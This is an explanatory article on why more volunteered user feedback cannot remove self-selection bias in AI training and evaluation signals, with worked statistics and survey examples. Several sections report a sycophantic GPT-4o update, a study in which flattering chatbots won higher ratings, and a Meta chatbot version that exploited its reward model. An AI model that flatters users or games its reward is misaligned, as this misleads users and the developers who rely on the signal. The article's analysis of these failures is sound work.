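# Why more user feedback cannot fix self-selection in AI training signals

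## How user feedback is collected and who is missing from it

Companies that run AI chatbots collect feedback when users press a thumbs-up button under an answer, type a correction, or vote for the better of two replies on a public website. Developers use this feedback to train the next model and to decide whether to release it. Nearly all of this feedback comes from people who chose to give it. Self-selection means that people or conversations enter the data through users' own choices rather than through a sample drawn by the analyst. It distorts the results when the choice to react is related to what the analyst wants to measure, for example when annoyed users press buttons more readily than contented ones.

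### From approval to training signal

The standard way to train a model on human approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025) divides the method into three steps in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human preferences and use them to train a separate reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number predicting how much people would approve of the answer. In the third step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

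Most preference data are comparisons, in which a person sees two answers, A and B, to the same prompt and picks one. The usual reward model gives each answer a score $r$ and estimates the probability that a person prefers A as $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a 2-point lead for A gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The reward model therefore learns the preferences of whoever supplied the choices, and the fitting procedure includes no check on who they were.

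Paid annotators still supply most of the preference data behind the best-known models, according to Lambert, but developers also use reactions from users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an additional reward signal. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), Nie, Guan and colleagues at Meta describe building chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained one small model to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up and another to predict whether the user would write again within ten minutes, and used both to pick training examples. They kept annotators' comparisons as the main reward because they found the user signals noisy even after heavy filtering.

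User reactions also help OpenAI and Meta decide whether to release a model. Both companies run A/B tests, in which some users get the new model while others keep the old one. OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. Meta compares how much people engage over a week.

Developers have good reason to want user feedback, because a machine's opinion is a poor substitute for it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that models resolved 9% to 32% more cases when they had users' feedback, and that automated judges often failed to detect the improvement. Users' reactions do contain real information, but developers misinterpret what that information is about.

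### What the data stand for

Thumbs data are the ratings that users volunteer on single responses, including hearts and similar reactions. A developer who looks at the share of thumbs-up usually wants to know what share of *all* the answers satisfied the people who got them. All of those answers are the target population, which is the full set of interactions or people that an analyst wants to draw a conclusion about.

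A deployment log is the stored record of conversations with a released AI system, whether or not users rated them. Meta's team selected training material from such logs and wanted it to match user traffic in language, region, conversation length and purpose. For a question about how last month's conversations went, an unfiltered log contains all of those conversations rather than a sample of them. But it becomes a self-selected sample when someone uses it to infer what the public wants from AI or what next year's users will ask.

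Crowdsourced votes come from sites such as Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two models' answers and pick a winner or call a tie. The site uses the votes to rank the models. People who visit a site to compare chatbots are a small part of the general population, but readers tend to use the ranking to judge which model people in general would prefer on their own questions.

### Four gates

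A retired bookkeeper might want help writing a letter to dispute a hospital bill. Her opinion of a chatbot's help reaches the developer as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only if she gets through four steps.

People have to choose to use a product before they can give feedback through it. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and pointed out that the interface accepts feedback only from someone who has already typed a prompt. They cite polls from that spring that found 14% to 16% of American adults had used ChatGPT. Many more people use chatbots now, but those who distrust them or can't get them to work still have no way to give feedback through the interface.

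Users who stay also contribute more feedback than users who leave. Someone who gets a bad letter from the model and never returns leaves one conversation in the log, while a neighbour who liked the model may leave hundreds. Departures can also raise the satisfaction rate without any change to the model. Suppose 600 of 1,000 newcomers are satisfied, and half of the dissatisfied 400 leave after a week. Satisfaction rises from 60% to 75%, because 600 of the remaining 800 users are satisfied. Nie and colleagues report two engagement measures. One averages only over users who engaged during the test, so a new version that drove off casual users could raise it. The other guards against this by counting everyone in the test group.

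The third gate is whether users have a way to give feedback and know about it. Some products have no feedback button, and a product may offer side-by-side comparisons to only some of its users. Among 78 respondents to Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey who reported giving no feedback through the interface, the most common reason, at 34.6%, was that they did not know they could.

Finally, she has to press the rating button. If the letter is fine, she may copy it into an email without rating it, and the developer can't distinguish her from a silent user who was bored or mildly disappointed. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) reports that explicit feedback often covers less than a few percent of interactions. Implicit signals such as copying also miss some satisfied users. According to *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026), people who ask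 factual questions often copy answers they like, while people who are just chatting rarely copy anything, however pleased they are.

Who does press? In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey daily users were likelier than others to have used the thumbs, though the association was weak. The survey can't settle much more than that. Its designers say outright that their respondents do not statistically represent any group, and they recruited some of them by asking beforehand whether they had submitted feedback. The finding that 84% had done so is therefore no guide to the ordinary rate. (A survey about who gives feedback has its own gates.)

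People drop out of a deployment log at the first two gates and out of thumbs data at all four. Survey statisticians would call most of this coverage error or nonresponse. Coverage error occurs when the list or channel that supplies a sample leaves out part of the target population, and nonresponse occurs when people within reach do not answer. In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) apply these terms to AI training and argue that the human data used for it commonly come from a self-selected sample. Only one of the errors they list shrinks as the amount of data grows.

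### The error that shrinks and the error that stays

Sampling error is the chance difference between samples collected in the same way. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging over all such samples.

Suppose a chatbot gave 100,000 answers last week and 80% of them satisfied the user. If 1% of satisfied users press thumbs-up and 3% of dissatisfied users press thumbs-down, the developer receives 800 thumbs-up and 600 thumbs-down and computes a satisfaction rate of 57%, with a 95% confidence interval from 54.6% to 59.7%. If the product grew a hundredfold, to ten million answers, the interval would narrow to between 56.9% and 57.4%, but the estimate would still be 23 points below the true rate of 80%.

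Analysts compute the interval's width from $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the share of thumbs-up among the ratings and $n$ is the number of ratings. The formula leaves out the 98,600 unrated answers of the first week, so the interval can't show whether their absence skews the result. Margins of error in ordinary surveys typically have the same limit, which *Representation*, a section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, explains with a famous failure.

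That failure is the 1936 poll of the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, which mailed about ten million ballots and got some 2.3 million back. Its final count, reprinted by History Matters, gave Alf Landon 57%, but Franklin Roosevelt won the election with 61% of the vote. Lusinchi (2012), in *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, reanalysed a 1937 Gallup survey and traced 13.7 of the 19.6 points of error to who replied. Nearly a third of Landon's supporters sent their ballots back, compared with only about a fifth of Roosevelt's. The usual explanation, a mailing list full of telephone and car owners, accounted for only the other 5.9 points.

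The magazine lacked a probability sample, one in which every member of the target population has a known, nonzero chance of being drawn. If the chatbot's developer drew just 100 of last week's answers at random and learned how each had gone, the interval would typically run from about 72% to 88%, which is wide but contains the true figure. Learning how each answer had gone is the hard part. If the developer emails those 100 users and most ignore the message, the results again cover only the people who chose to respond.

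Whether reweighting works depends on why some users give no feedback. Values are missing not at random when the chance of observing a value depends on the value itself, even after accounting for known traits. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* assumes this does not happen within a topic. It accepts that dissatisfied users are overrepresented in feedback, but assumes that among interactions on the same topic, whether one drew feedback is statistically independent of whether it was good. Under that assumption, the bias is easy to correct by computing the share of positive feedback in each topic, then weighting each topic by its share of all interactions instead of its share of the feedback. If programmers both complain more and rate more than people asking for recipes, this reduces the programmers' weight to their share of interactions.

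But if all 100,000 answers in the example were on one topic, reweighting by topic would leave the estimate at 57%. Annoyance itself led people to press the button, and topic does not capture annoyance. The ratings alone also cannot show whether the assumption behind reweighting holds, because testing it requires the verdicts that users did not give. Sometimes a known trait does account for much of the difference between people who respond and people who don't. The *Digest* had also asked people how they voted in 1932, and Lohr and Brick (2017) found in *Roosevelt Predicted to Win* that weighting the replies by that earlier vote would have predicted the right winner.

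### When everyone rates and the rating still misleads

If every user rated every answer, the last two gates would be gone, but a developer could still go wrong in two ways that don't depend on who responds.

User ratings may measure the wrong thing. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Some used a sycophantic version that endorsed what they had done, and the others used a version that did not. The researchers asked participants for ratings, so the results did not depend on who chose to volunteer one. Participants rated the sycophantic version 9% higher on quality, but its users were 10% less willing to repair the conflict and more convinced that they had been right. The study measured stated intentions rather than later conduct,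 but a separate experiment with written scenarios found effects in the same direction. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) again reported the drop in willingness across three experiments with 2,405 people, in a *Science* paper with the same title. Ratings from a larger or more representative group would measure more exactly how much people enjoy agreement.

The model may also exploit the rating. A reward model is an approximation, and training pushes the language model toward whatever scores well, including answers that score well by mistake. This happened with the twelfth version of Meta's chatbot. The reward model trained on user traffic scored the new version's answers above the old one's 70.7% of the time, when successful versions had usually won 50% to 65% of the time. A second reward model, trained on conversations with internal testers, scored the new version higher only 43.7% of the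 time. In the A/B test, the share of users engaging barely changed and the depth of their engagement fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also risen sharply. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard against the reward model, and from then on treated a win rate above 65% as a warning. The team kept collecting fresh judgments of the new model's answers, which do help with this problem. More judgments of the old model's answers would have helped little, because it seldom wrote the kind of answers that exploited the reward model's errors.

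Bad measurement, exploitation and selection can occur together in a live product. OpenAI finished rolling out a GPT-4o update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become markedly sycophantic. The A/B tests had looked good, though a few expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI believes that new reward signals, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This explanation fits bad measurement and exploitation reasonably well. Whether selection also contributed is unclear, because OpenAI did not publish who rated responses or how they differed from users who did not.

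## The mathematics of a small selection correlation

Even a slight difference between raters and everyone else can make an enormous set of ratings misleading. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018) derived a formula that shows how slight the difference can be. The formula splits the error of an average into three factors. One is the selection correlation, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. It is the correlation, across the target population, between being in the data and the value being measured. Like any correlation, it lies between −1 and 1, and it is zero when the cases in the data have the same average as the cases missing from it.

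Suppose the chatbot from the earlier example has 1,000,000 conversations in a month, each with a different user. As before, 80% of users are satisfied, and 1% of the satisfied and 3% of the dissatisfied press a button. The developer receives 14,000 ratings, 8,000 up and 6,000 down, so measured satisfaction is 57.1%, 22.9 points too low.

### Deriving the formula

Let $Y_i$ be 1 if conversation $i$ satisfied the user and 0 if it did not. Let $R_i$ be 1 if the user rated the conversation and 0 otherwise. Users rated $n$ of the $N$ conversations, so the developer observes a share $f = n/N$ of them, here 0.014. A bar over a letter means the average over all $N$ conversations, rated or not.

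The developer adds up $Y$ over the rated conversations and divides by the number of ratings. Multiplying by $R_i$ turns every unrated conversation into a zero, so the same sum can run over the whole population, and the developer's figure equals $\overline{RY}/\overline{R}$. Since $\overline{R}$ is just $f$, the error is

$$\frac{\overline{RY}}{f} - \overline{Y} \;=\; \frac{\overline{RY} - \overline{R}\,\overline{Y}}{f} \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,Y)}{f}.$$

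The numerator is the covariance between rating and being satisfied. In the example, $\overline{RY}$ is 0.008, because 8,000 of the million conversations were both rated and satisfactory. If rating and satisfaction were uncorrelated, $\overline{RY}$ would be 0.014 × 0.8 = 0.0112. The difference is −0.0032, and dividing it by 0.014 gives −0.2286, which is the 22.9-point gap.

A covariance equals the correlation times the two standard deviations. For a variable that is 1 with frequency $f$ and 0 otherwise, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Putting that in for $R$ and dividing by $f$ leaves Meng's identity:

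$$\text{error} \;=\; \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma.$$

Here $\rho$ is the selection correlation and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $Y$ over the population, which is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2} = 0.4$. The middle factor is 8.39. Solving for the correlation gives $\rho = -0.068$.

*Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (Kim and Wang, 2018) derives the same result in the same way, through the covariance. The derivation assumes nothing about why people rate, or even that rating involves chance. But *Comments on "Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples"* (Meng, 2022) gives two conditions that the data must meet. Everyone in the data must belong to the target population, which rules out ratings from bots or the company's own testers. The recorded values must also be correct, which rules out a polite thumbs-up from someone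 who didn't get what they needed.

The second condition causes trouble when an analyst learns the true value later and works backwards to the correlation, because the result measures selection only if nothing else contributed to the error. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) imagine a random sample from a population in which half the people are vaccinated, with an interviewer so intimidating that everyone claims to be vaccinated. The estimate is 50 percentage points too high. Putting that error into the identity produces a large "selection correlation", even though the sample was random.

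### Why −0.068 is large

In most research, a correlation of −0.068 would count as negligible. Its square is 0.0046, so satisfaction accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in who leaves a rating.

The correlation of −0.068 looks small partly because users rate so few conversations. When 98.6% of conversations have $R = 0$, whatever their quality, $R$ can't correlate strongly with $Y$. Meng gives the mathematical limits for yes-or-no outcomes. With 80% satisfaction and a 1.4% response rate, the correlation can't exceed 0.060 or fall below −0.238. It would reach −0.238 only if every rating came from a dissatisfied user, and the developer would then see a satisfaction rate of zero. So −0.068 is more than a quarter of the way from zero to the most negative possible value.

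A better comparison is with the correlation that a random draw would produce. Kim and Wang work out the case in which each conversation enters the data independently with probability $f$. The covariance then averages zero, but chance fluctuations typically give the correlation a size of about $1/\sqrt{N}$. For a million conversations that is 0.001, and the correlation for the self-selected ratings is 68 times as large.

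Random sampling works well because it makes the correlation shrink as the population grows. The middle factor in the identity is large when the observed share is small, and a correlation near $1/\sqrt{N}$ is small enough to cancel it. Nothing about how people decide to press a button would make the correlation shrink this way.

### Effective sample size

The identity lets us convert a number of volunteered ratings into an equivalent number of random ones. The effective sample size is the size of the simple random sample that would have the same mean squared error as the volunteered ratings.

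A simple random sample of $m$ conversations has a mean squared error of about $\sigma^2/m$ when $m$ is small next to $N$. By the identity, the squared error of the volunteered ratings is $\rho^2 \, \frac{1-f}{f} \, \sigma^2$. Setting the two equal, $\sigma^2$ drops out, and

$$n_{\text{eff}} \;\approx\; \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}.$$

For the chatbot this is 0.0142 divided by 0.00464, or about 3. A developer who picked three conversations at random and learned how each had gone would typically miss the true rate by about 23 points, which is how far off the 14,000 ratings are. (Strictly, the definition averages $\rho^2$ over repetitions of the whole rating process. With this many ratings the chance part is under half a point, so it hardly matters.)

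Meng gives an even more extreme example, in which a dataset covers half of all eligible American voters, around 115 million people, but a correlation of 0.05 limits the effective sample size to 400. He reports that audiences tended not to believe this, and answers that the surprising thing is how much a random sample can do. In the same paper, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 for Trump voters in a large 2016 survey.

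Survey researchers also use "effective sample size" for an older quantity, introduced by Leslie Kish, that measures how much precision a survey loses when some respondents carry much more weight than others. As *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out, it does not account for selection bias. A dashboard that weights its 14,000 ratings equally would have a Kish effective sample size of 14,000.

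The figure of three also applies only to estimating the overall satisfaction rate. The same ratings might be much more useful for other purposes, such as finding out which topics draw complaints about invented citations.

### Ten times the traffic

The identity explains why more traffic narrows the developer's confidence interval but doesn't change the estimate. If traffic grows to ten million conversations a month and users behave as before, none of the three factors changes. The error therefore stays at 22.9 points, while the stated 95% margin shrinks from ±0.82 points to ±0.26.

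The general rule comes from dividing the error by the standard error that a random sample of the same size would have, which is about $\sigma\sqrt{(1-f)/n}$. Both $\sigma$ and $1-f$ cancel, and what remains is

$$\frac{\text{error}}{\text{standard error}} \;=\; \rho\sqrt{N-1}.$$

So at a fixed correlation, the error measured in standard errors grows with the square root of the *population*. In the example, it rises from 68 to 215. Meng calls this the law of large populations and describes its practical consequence, the big data paradox, as "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

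This differs from what pollsters correctly teach about random samples, that a thousand people work about as well for a large country as for a small one. Random samples have this property because their correlation shrinks as $N$ grows, but users' tendency to complain more readily than they praise doesn't weaken when a company gains customers.

The paradox is milder for small biased samples because their wide margins of error sometimes include the true value by chance. With only 14 ratings, 8 up and 6 down, the developer's estimate would be 57% with a margin of about ±26 points, which just includes the true 80%. The estimate would be no better, but the wide margin would give people less reason to trust it.

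Effective sample size, by contrast, doesn't grow with traffic, because $N$ does not appear in its formula. Election surveys show this pattern. In *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, Chooi (2026) calculated effective sizes between 12 and 22 for American states whose actual samples ranged from 85 to 4,222 people.

### The response ratio

The selection correlation is convenient for algebra, but it is hard to picture, and a product team can't do much with it. For yes-or-no ratings, there is a simpler way to describe the same bias.

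Let $q$ be the true share of satisfied users. Let $a$ be the rate at which satisfied users rate and $b$ the rate at which dissatisfied users do. The developer receives $Nqa$ thumbs-up and $N(1-q)b$ thumbs-down. Dividing one by the other,

$$\frac{\text{thumbs-up}}{\text{thumbs-down}} \;=\; \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{a}{b}.$$

The left side is the odds of satisfaction that the developer sees, and $q/(1-q)$ is the true odds. The true odds are multiplied by the response ratio, $a/b$, which is the rate at which satisfied users give feedback divided by the rate at which dissatisfied users do. In the example, the true odds are 4 to 1 and the response ratio is 1/3, so the developer sees odds of 4 to 3, or a satisfaction rate of 57.1%.

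$N$ has cancelled, and so has the overall level of response. For a given true satisfaction rate the bias depends on the response ratio alone. If the company makes the buttons bigger and both groups rate ten times as often, the thumbs-up share stays where it was:

| Satisfied and dissatisfied users who rate | Ratings | Thumbs-up share | Stated 95% margin | Selection correlation | Effective sample size |
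|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.3% | 1,400 | 57.1% | ±2.59 points | −0.021 | 3 |
| 1% and 3% | 14,000 | 57.1% | ±0.82 points | −0.068 | 3 |
| 10% and 30% | 140,000 | 57.1% | ±0.26 points | −0.231 | 3 |
| 33.3% and 100% | 466,667 | 57.1% | ±0.14 points | −0.535 | 3 |

In the bottom row, the developer receives ratings from nearly half of all users, including every unhappy one, but the resulting estimate is no more accurate than with 1,400 ratings.

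Meng's paper contains the same result in another form. For yes-or-no outcomes, the effective sample size equals $\left(\frac{f}{a-b}\right)^2 \big/ \, q(1-q)$, so it depends on the gap between the two response rates, $a-b$, relative to the overall rate, $f$. A gap of two percentage points is very large when the overall rate is 1.4%. The same arithmetic applies in epidemiology when infected people are more likely to get tested, and *Addressing selection bias and measurement error in COVID-19 case count data* (2020) also uses separate sampling rates for the infected and the uninfected.

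More feedback helps when it brings the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users closer together. If a friendlier prompt doubled the rate among satisfied users to 2% and left the rate among dissatisfied users at 3%, the ratio would rise to 2/3 and the satisfied share of ratings would be 72.7%. A prompt that appeared only after an error message might have the opposite effect. If it doubled the dissatisfied rate to 6% and left the satisfied rate at 1%, the satisfied share would fall to 40%, even though the developer would have more ratings and a narrower margin of error.

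The next table shows how close to 1 the ratio has to be. It holds true satisfaction at 80% and the satisfied users' rate at 1%, and varies the dissatisfied users' rate. The last column is an upper limit, because sampling error can only lower the value.

| Dissatisfied users who rate | Response ratio | Thumbs-up share | Selection correlation | Effective sample size, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
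| 3% | 0.33 | 57.1% | −0.068 | 3 |
| 2% | 0.50 | 66.7% | −0.037 | 9 |
| 1.11% | 0.90 | 78.3% | −0.0044 | 529 |
| 1.05% | 0.95 | 79.2% | −0.0021 | 2,304 |
| 1.01% | 0.99 | 79.8% | −0.0004 | 61,504 |

With a ratio of 0.9, no number of ratings gives a more accurate estimate than 529 random ones. Few product teams would notice that satisfied users pressed the button 10% less often than dissatisfied ones, and they could not measure the difference from the ratings alone. The resulting error of 1.7 points is small enough for judging whether most users are happy, but too large for choosing between two versions that differ by a point.

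### The correlation is not a constant of the product

A single estimate of $\rho$, even from a careful audit, does not show that $\rho$ is a fixed property of the feedback button. If $\rho$ were fixed, the identity would imply that more feedback helps, since the factor $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$ falls as $f$ rises.

Suppose an audit finds $\rho = -0.068$ when 1.4% of users rate, and the company then raises both response rates tenfold. Someone who holds the correlation fixed will predict an error of 0.068 × 2.48 × 0.4, or 6.8 points. The actual error is 22.9 points, because the correlation has moved to −0.231. As long as the response ratio and true satisfaction stay the same, $\rho$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{f/(1-f)}$ and exactly offsets the apparent gain from more data.

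If the correlation stayed fixed as the response rate changed, people's behavior would have to change drastically. At a response rate of 0.14%, a correlation of −0.068 would mean that only about 7% of the ratings were thumbs-up, even though 80% of users were satisfied.

The correlation also changes when the product changes. If the response rates stay at 1% and 3% while true satisfaction rises from 80% to 95%, the correlation goes from −0.068 to −0.042. An analyst who used it as an index of data quality would conclude that the feedback channel had become more representative, even though every user is exactly as likely as before to rate a good or a bad conversation.

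Reinhart and Tibshirani, who ran one of the surveys that critics had judged by its correlation, press this objection with a model of a vaccination survey. Half the population is four times as likely to respond as the other half, and twice as likely to be vaccinated. These ratios stay constant. When true coverage is 30%, the survey estimate is 36%, and when true coverage is 60%, the estimate is 72%. Under the sample and population sizes they assume, the correlation nearly doubles as coverage rises from 30% to 60%. They conclude that nobody should use the correlation to rank surveys from different times or places, and they seem clearly right on that point.

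The identity remains exact for any one dataset, but their criticism does limit Meng's idea that correlations observed in one election could inform expectations about the next. That idea is reasonable when the two surveys reach a similar share of voters and the races are about equally close. It is poorly suited to a chatbot whose feedback rate shifts with every redesign. For thumbs data, the response ratio is better to carry over from one dataset to the next because it at least describes something users do, though it can change too.

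### What the ratings cannot reveal

A developer who knew the response ratio could correct for self-selection by dividing the observed odds by it. For example, odds of 4 to 3 divided by 1/3 give 4 to 1, or 80%. But the ratings contain no information about the ratio.

Every one of the following products yields 8,000 thumbs-up and 6,000 thumbs-down from a million conversations:

- 40% of users are satisfied, and 2% of the satisfied and 1% of the dissatisfied rate.
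- 57.1% are satisfied, and 1.4% of both groups rate.
- 80% are satisfied, and 1% and 3% rate.
- 95% are satisfied, and 0.84% and 12% rate.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* describes the problem as two equations in three unknowns. The developer has two counts and wants to know the satisfaction rate and both response rates. More data makes the two counts more precise but does not add a third count. Meng similarly argues that if an analyst could estimate the selection correlation from the sample, the identity would give the exact error, and nobody would need the missing cases.

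Without any assumptions, the developer knows only that at least 8,000 users were satisfied and at least 6,000 were not. The other 986,000 could all have been dissatisfied or all satisfied, so true satisfaction lies between 0.8% and 99.4%. The width of that interval, 98.6 percentage points, equals the share of users who gave no rating.

Economists call such limits bounds under partial identification. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies them to a *New York Times*/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024, which also had a response rate of about 1.4%. The conventional estimate gave Donald Trump 54.4% of the two-party vote, plus or minus 2.5 points. Without assumptions about the people who did not respond, the paper's estimate becomes 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. Even an unlimited number of respondents would not reduce the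 49.3-point margin if the response rate stayed the same.

Pollsters might fairly reply that they know something about non-respondents. Dominitz and Manski agree that some assumptions are credible, and show how much each one narrows the margin of error. If between 30% and 70% of non-respondents favoured Trump, the margin of error falls to 19.7 points. If non-respondents' support for him was zero to ten points lower than respondents', the estimate becomes 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1 points. Almost all of that precision comes from the assumption rather than the 1,532 interviews.

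The same exercise works for the chatbot if we put limits on the response ratio. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* assumes that dissatisfied users are typically 1.5 to 6 times as likely to give feedback as satisfied ones. If so, 57.1% satisfaction in the ratings means true satisfaction is between 66.7% and 88.9%. This range is much narrower than 0.8% to 99.4%, and it excludes the naive figure. But it is still 22 points wide, and even a billion ratings would not narrow it.

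Choosing such a range is harder. The paper suggests that operators can set it from their dashboards, but acknowledges that this requires guessing the true satisfaction rate. In its example, a product gets twice as many thumbs-down as thumbs-up. If true satisfaction is anywhere between 30% and 70%, dissatisfied users could be 0.9 to 4.7 times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. The paper considers this uncertainty benign, but it is a fivefold range in the quantity that decides the answer. At the lower end, dissatisfied users are even less likely to respond than satisfied ones, so the dashboard doesn't seem to help much.

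### When comparisons survive

Developers often care less about the level of satisfaction than about whether a new model beats the old one. A biased measure can still be good enough for that, just as a bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy still shows when you lose weight.

Suppose model A satisfies 80% of its users and model B satisfies 85%, each over a million conversations. If the response ratio is 1/3 for both, the satisfaction rate among users who give feedback is 57.1% for A and 65.4% for B. Both are far below the true rates, but B still ranks correctly above A.

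The response ratio multiplies each model's odds of satisfaction, so when it is equal for both models it cancels out of the odds ratio, which is B's odds divided by A's. The true odds are 5.67 and 4, and the observed odds are 1.89 and 1.33. Both pairs give a ratio of 1.42. The difference in percentage points does change, from a true gap of 5 points to an observed gap of 8.2. A team that reports "satisfaction up 8 points" would therefore be right that satisfaction rose but would overstate the increase.

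If B's response ratio falls from 1/3 to 1/5, perhaps because B makes fewer but worse mistakes that make users angrier, B's figure drops to 53.1% and B appears to be the worse model. With a million conversations for each model, the two figures are about seven standard errors apart, so a developer who ran an ordinary significance test would reject the better model with high confidence.

In general, the observed odds ratio equals the true odds ratio multiplied by B's response ratio divided by A's. The ranking stays the same as long as B's response ratio is more than $1/1.42$, or about 71%, of A's. In the example, A's dissatisfied users are 3 times as likely to rate as its satisfied users, and the ranking reverses only if B's dissatisfied users are more than 4.25 times as likely to rate as its satisfied users.

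That margin for error shrinks as the models get closer. If B satisfied 81% of users instead of 85%, the true odds ratio would be 1.07, and a rise from 3 times to 3.2 times would reverse the order. Successive versions of a mature product probably differ by about one point more often than by five.

There is little reason to expect response ratios to match so exactly. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* notes that responses differ in how likely they are to draw feedback actions such as copying, and different models write different responses. Randomly assigning users to the two models makes the groups alike at the start, but it doesn't ensure that the ratios match, because users decide whether to give feedback afterwards, in reaction to the model they were given.

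A developer could make the stronger assumption that both response rates, and not just their ratio, are the same for the two models. There are then four counts and four unknowns, so the equations can be solved. With 8,000 thumbs-up and 6,000 thumbs-down for A, and 8,500 and 4,500 for B, they give the correct 80% and 85%. But if 3.3% of B's dissatisfied users rate instead of 3%, the equations give 73.7% and 78.3%. The solution fits the four counts perfectly in both cases, so the developer could not tell from the data that the second pair of estimates is more than six points too low.

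Comparisons over time need the same condition, with last month and this month in place of A and B. The condition is more likely to hold over a short period in which neither the interface nor the user base has changed much. There is some encouraging evidence from vaccine surveys. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) found that one large Facebook survey in the United States had a median effective sample size of 15 for the level of vaccination and about 10,000 for the change between consecutive readings. The condition is less likely to hold across a new model release, because the release changes what people are reacting to just when the developer wants to make the comparison.

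## Large samples checked against a known truth

Ratings alone aren't enough to measure their bias, but sometimes another source provides the right answer. Election officials count votes and health agencies count vaccine doses, so an analyst can subtract those counts from a survey's estimates to find the survey's error. In an older case, researchers at Yahoo! obtained the right answer themselves by asking people to rate songs they had not picked.

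### The 2016 election

Meng based his estimate for Trump voters on the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey of Americans run by the polling firm YouGov. Most of its respondents come from panels that people volunteer to join. He kept the 35,829 respondents whom public records confirmed as voters, so he did not have to guess who would turn out. For each state, he knew Trump's share in the survey, his share of the actual vote, the number of respondents and the number of voters. The only unknown in the identity was the selection correlation, so he solved for it in all 50 states and Washington, D.C.

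Almost all of the 51 correlations for Trump voters were negative, and they centred on about −0.005, while those for Clinton voters centred on zero. The two sets aren't mirror images because respondents could also favour a third party or say they were undecided. Meng left out the survey's weights because they are meant to correct for who answered, and he wanted to measure that effect before any correction.

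Meng's best-known comparison, between 2.3 million people and 400, is a thought experiment. Up to 50 polls a day came out late in the campaign, and he guessed that together they might have reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. He then assumed that this pool had a correlation of −0.005, which makes its effective sample size 0.0101 divided by 0.000025, or about 400. A random sample of 400 has a margin of error of about 5 points, but the usual formula would give the pool a margin of less than 0.07 points.

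At 1% coverage, a small difference in response rates is enough to produce that correlation. If the country were evenly split, and 0.95% of Trump's supporters and 1.05% of everyone else answered, Trump's support in the pool would be 47.5%.

The weakest step is applying the survey's correlation to the pool. The survey reached only about 0.026% of the people who voted, and the pool would have reached nearly forty times that share. If people's response behaviour stays the same, the correlation grows with coverage. At the survey's coverage, −0.005 corresponds to an error of roughly 15 points and an effective sample size of about 10. A pool whose respondents were as unrepresentative as the survey's would also have an effective size of about 10, however many people it contained. So 400 looks too high for raw, unweighted reports of this kind. It is of little use for judging published polls, which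 pollsters weight before release. Some of the error may not come from selection, because respondents who said "undecided" and then voted for Trump would also widen the gap.

Meng also used the state results to test his law of large populations. On a logarithmic plot of error, measured in standard errors, against the number of voters, the law predicts a slope of 0.5, while a survey without selection would have a slope of zero. He found a slope of 0.44 for Trump (standard error 0.09) and 0.15 for Clinton (standard error 0.16). The 95% intervals for Trump's share contained the true result only in Washington, D.C., Hawaii and Vermont, and only barely. Big states had more respondents and therefore narrower intervals, but the extra respondents did not bring the estimates closer to the truth.

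### Three surveys of one vaccination campaign

In early 2021, three online surveys asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted first doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compares the surveys with the CDC count from January to May. None of the surveys had used that count to adjust its estimates.

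| Survey | How it recruited people | Typical size | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | Daily random samples of active Facebook users, invited in their news feed | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Random sample of households with a known phone number or email address, invited by text or email | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | Standing panel, recruited by post from randomly drawn addresses | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

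Both large surveys overestimated vaccination. The CDC's count was also flawed, mostly because states reported late, so Bradley and colleagues recalculated the surveys' errors assuming the count was off by 5% in either direction. The errors were then 14 to 20 percentage points for the Facebook survey, 11 to 17 for the Household Pulse and 1 to 7 for Ipsos, so both large surveys were still much less accurate than the small one.

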